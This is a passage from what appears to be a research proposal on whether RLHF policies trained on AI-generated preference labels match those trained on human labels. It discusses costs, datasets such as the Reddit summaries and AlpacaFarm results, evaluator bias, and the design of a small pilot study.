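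### What would stay open

The policies would have at most 32 billion parameters, and people could check most of the answers. The results might not hold for a frontier model whose work neither annotators nor the AI labeler can follow.

Human evaluators could favor the policy trained on human labels because they share the annotators' biases. If both groups like confident answers, for example, that policy has an advantage even when its answers are no better. Recruiting evaluators from the people who will use the model and counting factual errors separately would reduce this problem but not remove it.

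Better AI labelers would probably be available by the time people finished 3.4 million judgments. But relabeling the whole pool would cost only about $30,000, so researchers could repeat the AI half of the study without buying new human training labels. They would still have to pay for training and human comparisons, and the old responses would gradually become less like those of current models.

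### A first test with existing labels

*AlpacaFarm* (2023), which introduced a way to simulate human feedback with language models, already trained policies on human and AI labels and had people judge them. A policy trained with PPO on human labels had a win rate of 55%, compared with 50% for one trained on GPT-4's labels and 43% for one trained on labels from simulated annotators designed to vary as much as people do.

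This is evidence against parity, from the same year as the first version of the Google study. Real annotators are also noisy, so noise may not explain why GPT-4's labels did worse. But a 5-point gap between two such win rates is statistically significant only with more than about 770 comparisons per policy, even before accounting for variation between training runs. GPT-4 was also a much weaker labeler than current models.

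Other datasets could support a small version of the new study. The roughly 10,000 pairs that Miranda and colleagues used already have both human and AI labels, and are enough for the smallest subset. Majority labels could come from the four datasets used in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which include MultiPref and have at least two judgments per response, although reward models supplied the judgments in one of them. Anthropic's dialogue data is larger, but Shen and colleagues suspect that its labels are unusually noisy, because reward models trained on it lost confidence faster when the researchers flipped labels.

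The Reddit summaries are probably the best place to start. The training set has 92,858 human-labeled pairs, and AI labels for all of them would cost less than $1,000. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* comes with open code for the whole pipeline and uses one learning rate throughout, so researchers could skip most of the tuning. For each kind of label, they could train five policies on 10,000 pairs and five more on the full set. Comparing the policies would take 11,600 human judgments, or $11,600 at $1 each.

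The summaries came from many older models, so the pairs wouldn't match what the new policies write. The test would also be too small to detect most plateaus. A bias that stopped all progress after 10,000 pairs would make a difference of only about 2.4 points by 92,858 pairs. The test would, however, give a first estimate of how much human-judged win rates vary between training runs. Each pair of runs would get about 1,160 comparisons, with a rating error of 1.5 points, so the estimate could reveal a large spread but couldn't distinguish a spread of half a point from one of a full point. It would still help researchers decide whether the larger study needs closer to 5 runs per condition or 20.
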